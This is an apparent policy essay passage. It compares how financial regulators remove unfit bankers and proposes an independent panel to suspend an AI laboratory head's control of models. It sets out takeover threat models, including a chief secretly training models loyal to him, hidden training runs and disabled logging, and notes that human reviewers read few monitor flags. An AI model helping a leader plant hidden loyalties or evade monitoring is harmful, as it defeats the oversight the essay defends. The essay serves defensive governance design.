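A written standard and an appeal also help a finding withstand challenge. In Staley's case the Tribunal could compare his conduct with rules that already bound him when he approved the letter. Because it heard his evidence and reduced his fine, he would find it hard to say that the FCA had simply got its way. The courts do not always agree, though. In 2021 the FCA decided to ban Markos Markou, who ran a small mortgage broker, and to fine him £25,000. The Tribunal told the FCA to reconsider the ban and drop the fine. The Court of Appeal then found the ban correct and set a fine of £10,000. The case ended only in 2025, when the Supreme Court refused to hear Markou's appeal.

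A regulator's finding is less secure when it rests on a court's verdict, because the verdict can be overturned. Harris-Davison (2026), in *FCA revokes ban on Libor traders after court overturns rate-rigging convictions*, reports that the FCA lifted its bans on four traders after the Court of Appeal overturned their convictions for manipulating benchmark interest rates.

### Complaints about delay, fines and publicity

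Delay is the most serious complaint. The Staley case took five years and seven months from the start of the investigation to the final notice, and by then Staley had been out of the job for more than three and a half years. In July 2026 the Tribunal upheld bans on two pension advisers, Heather Dunne and Richard Fenech, in a case about advice that Dunne gave between 2015 and 2017. Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* reports that delay was one reason the Tribunal cut their fines.

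The FCA (2026) says it is committed to balancing thoroughness with speed. Some of the time a case takes also protects the accused. Staley's challenge in the Tribunal took two years, and he was entitled to every stage of it. The 22 months before he saw any preliminary conclusions are harder to defend, because the FCA had obtained the crucial emails near the beginning.

People the FCA has punished also object to the size of its fines. Mishcon de Reya found in a 2025 review of enforcement that the Tribunal had lowered the penalty in every case the FCA won. In the pensions case, the FCA had set the fines on the basis that all of Dunne's advice broke the rules, but the Tribunal found that 18 per cent of her clients had received unsuitable advice.

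The Tribunal reduced Staley's fine because Barclays had cancelled deferred shares that the FCA had counted as part of his income. The FCA argued that if fines fell whenever an employer cancelled a bonus, people would have a reason to fight cases instead of settling them. The Tribunal answered that regulators could raise a fine that was too small to deter others.

Bans have survived Tribunal review much better than fines, but that does not prove that the FCA is good at judging character. The Tribunal has less power over bans, which usually matter more to a person's career. It can set a fine itself, but on a ban it asks only whether the FCA could reasonably have made the decision, and sends the case back if not.

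Others complain that the FCA publishes its decisions before the Tribunal has heard the case. *Upper Tribunal rejects attack on privacy jurisprudence* (2026), published by 3VB, the chambers of the FCA's barrister, describes a failed challenge by applicants who argued that publication would damage one man's reputation and defeat the purpose of going to the Tribunal. Publication lets clients and employers protect themselves during a case that may last years. But Staley's departure shows how much harm an untested finding can do, and a later victory would not have given him back his job.

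### Illness and future conduct

The American removal power is poorly suited to cases of illness. If a bank's chief executive with early dementia forgot warnings and approved disastrous loans, the agency could probably show unsafe practice and a loss. It would struggle to show culpability, because someone who no longer understands a risk is neither dishonest nor wilfully ignoring it. The British test of competence and capability is wide enough to cover him, but British regulators have no standing panel of doctors like the one Herbert Abrams proposed, and they would probably learn of the illness only if the bank told them.

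Regulators have had little need to work out how to judge whether a chief executive is too sick to do the job, because the company's board can replace him without proving it. This does not help if he controls the board, as Odey did.

Predicting conduct is also difficult. A ban is supposed to protect the public in the future, and the Tribunal insists that bans are not mainly meant to punish. Yet the evidence is almost entirely about the past: what the person did, whether he has a disciplinary record and whether he is sorry. When Staley argued that there was no reason to think he would repeat his conduct, the Tribunal treated the point as neutral.

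Regulators approving someone for a post have to predict how that person will behave, and they depend heavily on what the candidate and the firm disclose. Staley needed their approval when he joined Barclays, four years before they obtained his emails with Epstein. In 2018 they fined him £642,430 over his response to an anonymous letter that raised concerns about hiring at the bank, but they let him stay because the case involved a lack of care, not of integrity. He approved the misleading letter about Epstein the following year.

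## What an independent panel for the head of an AI laboratory would need

British regulators could end Jes Staley's career at Barclays because a bank needs a licence to operate. AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, need no such licence in the United States, and nobody outside them approves the people who run them. A brief search found no published proposal for an independent panel to judge whether the head of a laboratory should stay in charge. The design below is therefore inferred from the cases of presidents, governors and bankers, and from two closely related works.

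*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, lists the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power. In one scenario, a chief executive tells the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, until it reaches systems that armed forces use. This would require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and the report does not estimate how many leaders would want to try.

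Their remedies include strong independent boards, security rules that bind even senior executives, and AI systems that alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. In a footnote, they suggest that a legislature could approve the removal of top officials, but only in a single, centralised AI project. They do not recommend that companies create a body to judge their own head.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It proposes an independent supervisor inside each laboratory with the power to halt training runs (the computation that produces a new model) above a set size, the release of models above a set capability, and AI agents working outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. A separate body of five to seven members would judge whether each laboratory had explained in public, in a way others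 could check, who can stop which activities. Neither the supervisor nor this body would judge the chief executive's health or honesty. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

### How a chief executive differs from a president

The board of an American company can normally dismiss its chief executive at any time, for any reason or none. Directors who think he is ill do not need a diagnosis, a vice president's signature or a two-thirds vote to dismiss him, so most companies do not need a medical panel.

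The board's power weakens when the chief controls the votes that elect it, as Crispin Odey did at his investment company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would presumably need the support of three other founders to decide how it is voted. An independent trust elects a majority of the directors, and the founders' share does not count in those elections. Even so, the structure could make it harder to remove directors by shareholder vote, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

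A company also has no elected vice president to take over. The board names a stand-in when it needs one, and it can change its mind. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in the few days between dismissing Sam Altman and rehiring him (Wade and Bach, 2023).

People worry that a president may become confused, but with the head of an AI laboratory they worry mostly that he will be healthy and use the company's models for himself, which doctors cannot test for. A president also needs many officials to carry out an improper order, while the head of a laboratory may soon need very few employees. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company adopts. The report finds that people still make the final decisions on matters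 such as releasing a model, but those people are senior staff, including the chief executives themselves.

### Nvidia in November 2026

The most recent test of a board's judgment in the AI industry came at Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. On 8 November its board announced an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Nvidia is not an AI laboratory, and the questions about Huang concerned security and conduct, not health.

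Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive on 11 November, according to a regulatory filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). The company named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and Harvey Jones as the first chair of its board, but gave no reason for the resignation.

On 17 November, Jones told investors that Huang had disclosed "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". He said the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to bring him back. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang had said earlier that day he would return if the board let him. One investor in the company had complained that the directors were acting before anyone knew the facts.

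President Trump then publicly urged Nvidia to take Huang back, and Vice President Vance urged board members to do so. *Nvidia shares jump more than 30% on reinstatement of Jensen Huang* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites unnamed people as saying that the board made its decision on Sunday 22 November without consulting Kress or other senior executives. Nvidia announced the unanimous reinstatement the next morning, and its shares closed more than 31 per cent higher that day. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

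The reversal may have been right. The board said that it had spoken with Huang several times and was satisfied with his candour, and some candidates to succeed him had withdrawn. But Nvidia published no new facts, and its investigation into the reported intelligence effort had not finished. Nvidia said that advice from senior officials had made it confident that his return posed no security risk. Mint's *Nvidia stock skyrockets 30% after Jensen Huang becomes CEO again* notes that the company did not name the officials or say what they had told the board. The officials worked for a president who wanted Huang back and who, as Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* reports from Reuters, owns Nvidia shares.

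An independent panel could have required the board to wait for the investigators and publish its reasons, but it would have faced the same pressure. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in a day, and anyone who had held out against Huang's return would have had to explain that to shareholders. The share price reflects what investors thought Huang was worth to the company's profits, but it is not evidence of whether he was a security risk.

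### Who watches the laboratories now

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like the most natural host for a panel. Anthropic describes it as five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under arrangements meant to prevent them from having a financial interest in the company. The trust could use its power over board seats to replace directors who protected a failing or dishonest chief executive. It would then have to rely on the new directors to dismiss the chief executive, because the prospectus gives it no direct power to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

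The trust is also less secure than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. Trustees would have a reason to hesitate before finding against the chief if they knew that doing so might cost them their powers. A panel could report to the trust, but its existence should not depend on the trust.

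Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October 2026 consisted of two outside directors. The company is exempt from the Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee because the trust controls the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it has used the exemption to give a seat on its nominating committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister.

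OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business when the company reorganised in October 2025. At first almost the same people sat on both boards, so the parent was hardly an independent judge of the directors. OpenAI's safety committee is more independent of the chief executive. Altman left it in 2024, and Fortune (2024) reports that it gained the authority at that time to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The Tribune's *AI's humanity takeover?* described it in 2025 as a four-person panel that could halt releases. However, the committee judges models rather than the chief executive, and a model that the chief executive kept secret would never come up for release.

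*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' published safety policies, gave OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver 90 per cent each for having a board risk committee responsible for AI safety. No other company scored above 25 per cent on this measure. The review covers only what companies had documented, and Anthropic has since disclosed its committee.

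Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a laboratory with an employee's access. They could gather information for a panel, though Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that they can warn and publish but cannot stop anything. The White House accord that six technology companies signed that month would be no better as a host for the panel. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, with an overseer whom Trump would name. Two months later, Trump was pressing the directors of Nvidia, one of the six signatories, to reinstate Huang.

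### The case for leaving it to boards and regulators

A reasonable objection is that a board which can dismiss a chief executive at will does not need a panel. Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation three days after announcing their investigation, whereas the FCA took more than five years to finish its case against Staley. Directors know the business and owe legal duties to the company. A panel would give a chief executive's enemies another way to attack him and timid directors an excuse to wait for its verdict.

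If boards fail, Congress could give a regulator the same power over AI laboratories that bank regulators already have over bankers. A law would bind every laboratory, including those that would never agree to a panel.

This argument is convincing when the chief executive of a company with an independent board falls ill. It is weaker when the chief executive controls the votes, and weaker still when directors do not know what he is doing. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, says she and fellow board members learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. A regulator with the right to inspect laboratories would help with both problems. But Davidson and colleagues fear heads of state as much as chief executives, and a regulator the president could dismiss would be a poor check on a chief executive the president favoured.

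A panel is therefore worth having for the narrow purpose of taking control away from a laboratory head who cannot use it safely, or who has misused it, when the laboratory's board cannot or will not do so.

### Authority and members

A laboratory's board could create the panel by contract without waiting for a law. The contract would cover only who may authorise training runs, releases and changes to a model's safeguards, and the directors would still decide whether to dismiss the chief. This limit makes the panel less useful to anyone who merely wants the chief's job. It also makes the contract easier to defend in court, since a judge might not enforce an agreement that took the choice of chief executive away from the board altogether.

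Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a laboratory facing a stop could withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad. The contract could require a year's notice of withdrawal and let any open case continue. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers could refuse to deal with a laboratory that left. These measures would not bind a determined owner forever, so a panel that proved useful would eventually need to be backed by statute.

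Several laboratories could share one panel, and the plan that Rosenbacke and colleagues drew up for their own independent body would suit it well. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No laboratory under review would have a seat. A common fund would pay for the panel, and no contributor could give more than 20 per cent of it, so it would need at least five contributors.

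Their plan does not settle who would choose the members. Having professional bodies nominate them, as Kenya does, would be better than letting laboratories choose. It would also be better than the equal party appointments in Jamie Raskin's bill, which would make a company's management a partisan question. Five members would be enough: a retired judge in the chair, two people who have run or audited large computing systems, a former bank supervisor and a doctor. In a case of illness, outside neurologists and psychiatrists would report on the chief's impairment, and the five would decide whether he could still do the job. Most people who understand these systems have worked for a laboratory or hope to, so members should have to wait some years after serving before taking a laboratory's money.

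### Two grounds and several triggers

The panel would need two separate grounds. One is inability, from illness or any other cause. The other is misuse of control, meaning that the head has used the laboratory's models, computing power or security permissions outside its written rules, or has hidden their use from the people entitled to know.

A general test of fitness would be a mistake because it would invite the panel to rule on a chief's character or politics, raising the same problems as when psychiatrists diagnosed Barry Goldwater from a distance. The second ground concerns acts, which leave records, and it would also keep the panel out of disputes about strategy. A chief who openly decides to build a model faster than his critics think wise may be reckless, but that is a matter for directors and lawmakers.

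A panel would need rules set in advance to judge whether the leader had broken them. Davidson and colleagues suggest some, such as a ban on using AI systems to get around the company's security or to plant hidden loyalties in new models. A laboratory could also bar any individual from having sole access to its most capable system.

No one the chief can dismiss should control whether a review begins. A director, the head of security or the leader of the embedded evaluators could each ask for one, as could the trustees at Anthropic. Any employee could report a concern in confidence, and three of the panel's five members could open a case based on it. Some events should start a review automatically, so that no one has to take the risk of asking for one. Examples are a large block of computing power that no approved project accounts for, or the chief switching off logging on his own account.

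### Evidence

Raskin's commission could examine a president only with his cooperation. A laboratory can make cooperation a condition of its head's job. He would agree to a baseline test of memory, attention and planning when he starts, and to an examination if the panel orders one. If he refused, his authority over the models would be suspended until he agreed. The doctors' findings would stay private, and the panel would publish only whether his authority had changed and on what ground.

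In a case of misuse, the panel would need its own access to records of who gave which instruction to which system. The volume of records is a problem. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. Laboratories disclose information about their monitoring voluntarily, and each chooses its own measures.

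To understand the records, the panel would need a permanent technical staff who knew what normal activity looked like. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. Internal auditors could help. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that they report directly to the board, and the contract could require them to send the panel a copy of their reports. But the chief often sits on the board and could learn what they had found.

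Some evidence should come from outside the company. The FCA caught Staley partly because his former employer had kept documents that he did not control. Similarly, the cloud provider's bills and the data centre's electricity use would show that a laboratory had run a large computation, even if someone had erased the laboratory's own records.

### Suspending control of the models

A panel can give advice, suspend a leader or remove him. Advice alone would fail against a laboratory head who controlled his board, and removal belongs to the directors. Suspension suits a laboratory because its head, unlike a president, can lose part of his power. He could keep his title, his shares and his dealings with customers while someone else approved training runs and releases.

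The table gives one possible timetable. The exact numbers are guesses, but it should be easier to start a short suspension than to keep a long one.

| Step | Votes needed | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency suspension | Three of five | Same day | A stand-in controls the models for seven days |
| Extension, after hearing the chief | Four of five | Within the seven days | Suspension continues for up to 60 days |
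| Finding, with published reasons | Four of five | Within the 60 days | Suspension continues, and the board has 14 days to decide whether to keep the chief |
| Appeal to three outside arbitrators | Two of three | 21 days from filing | Arbitrators confirm or end the suspension, which stays in force meanwhile |
| Return after recovery or correction | Three of five | Ten days from the request | The chief regains control |

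If the panel missed a deadline, the chief would get his authority back, as a president does when Congress fails to vote. But the clock should stop while he refuses an examination or withholds records, or he could win by stalling. In an appeal, the panel would have to prove its case again, on the balance of probabilities, before people who had taken no part in the original finding.

The board would name the stand-in in advance and tell the panel. A relative or fellow founder of the chief would be a poor choice, which would rule out the president at Anthropic. The stand-in should also have limited powers, because an ambitious deputy might otherwise have a reason to start a case. The stand-in could continue existing work but would need the panel's consent to begin an unusually large training run, release a new model or loosen its safeguards.

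### Rivals, investors and governments

A shared panel would learn secrets that rival laboratories would pay for, and a rival could try to use the panel to slow a competitor. Members and staff should hold no shares in any AI company, and competitors should have no right to start a case. Competitors could send evidence like anyone else, but the panel would publish that it came from a competitor.

Investors are harder to keep out because they can influence the panel without contacting it. A listed laboratory would probably have to announce a suspension, and its shares might fall sharply within minutes. The panel can at least make sure that its members' pay and terms do not depend on the share price. It could also describe an emergency suspension as a precaution and give a date for the next decision, so that investors would not read the suspension as a verdict.

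Governments have a better claim to be heard. They may know things about foreign spies that a company cannot discover, and the panel would need members with security clearance to receive that information. Officials should give evidence in writing, under their own names, and the panel should publish a list of its contacts with them even when it has to keep the contents secret. With such a record, Nvidia's shareholders would have known which officials had vouched for Huang and whether any intelligence agency had done so, though this might not have changed the outcome.

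### A chief who has a stroke

Suppose the founder of a laboratory holds 60 per cent of its votes and has a stroke one evening. He is unconscious, so nobody disputes that he cannot work. The stand-in takes over that night, and the panel confirms the arrangement the next morning based on the hospital's report. Indiana's judges did much the same for Governor O'Bannon.

Five weeks later he comes back to the office. He speaks normally and says he has recovered, but he approves a model's release on Monday and on Wednesday denies having done so. The directors are worried, but he can replace any of them. One director and the head of security ask the panel for a review. The neurologists find that his scores for attention and planning are well below those from the day he took the job.

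Four members vote to suspend his authority to approve releases and training runs, and they schedule another examination in two months. Furious, he replaces two directors and gives notice to withdraw from the contract. Neither step gives him back control of the models, since the notice takes a year to take effect. If his scores recover, three votes will restore his authority.

The laboratory head's test scores would be as hard to interpret as a president's, but a mistake would do less harm, because he would keep most of his job and the panel would reassess him within weeks. If he had not controlled the company's votes, the directors would have extended his sick leave without needing a panel.

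### A concealed training run

Now suppose the chief is in perfect health. He tells three trusted engineers to train a new model that will follow his private instructions over the company's rules. They label the work as maintenance, and AI agents write most of the code. Perhaps six people in the company could work out what is happening, and four of them are involved.

An automated monitor might flag one of the agents' records, but people read only one flag in 2,000, so probably nobody would see it. The cloud provider's bill is more useful because it shows far more computing than the approved projects needed, which automatically starts a review. That afternoon three panel members vote for an emergency suspension. The head of security blocks the chief's and engineers' accounts, halts the run and copies the logs somewhere none of them can reach.

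He says he kept the project quiet because he feared that a spy in the company would steal it. That could be true, and laboratories do have good reasons for secrecy. The contract should therefore let a chief register a secret project with the panel under seal, without telling his colleagues. If he registered this project and it matches its description, he gets his authority back. If he never registered it, the panel does not have to work out his motive, because hiding a large training run from everyone entitled to know about it is misuse regardless.

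The head of the laboratory could also say that the government had asked for the project. The panel could check this with a named official, but if the president backed the head, the panel could do little more than publish its finding and leave Congress and the courts to act.

The plan also assumes that someone can block the chief's account. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing the work of building a model among different teams, having several people review the code, and securing systems against even the most senior insiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a right to stop a system is of little use if nobody has the technical means to stop it. These controls have to be in place before the training run begins, because a panel acting later might depend on systems that the chief had already trained to ignore it.
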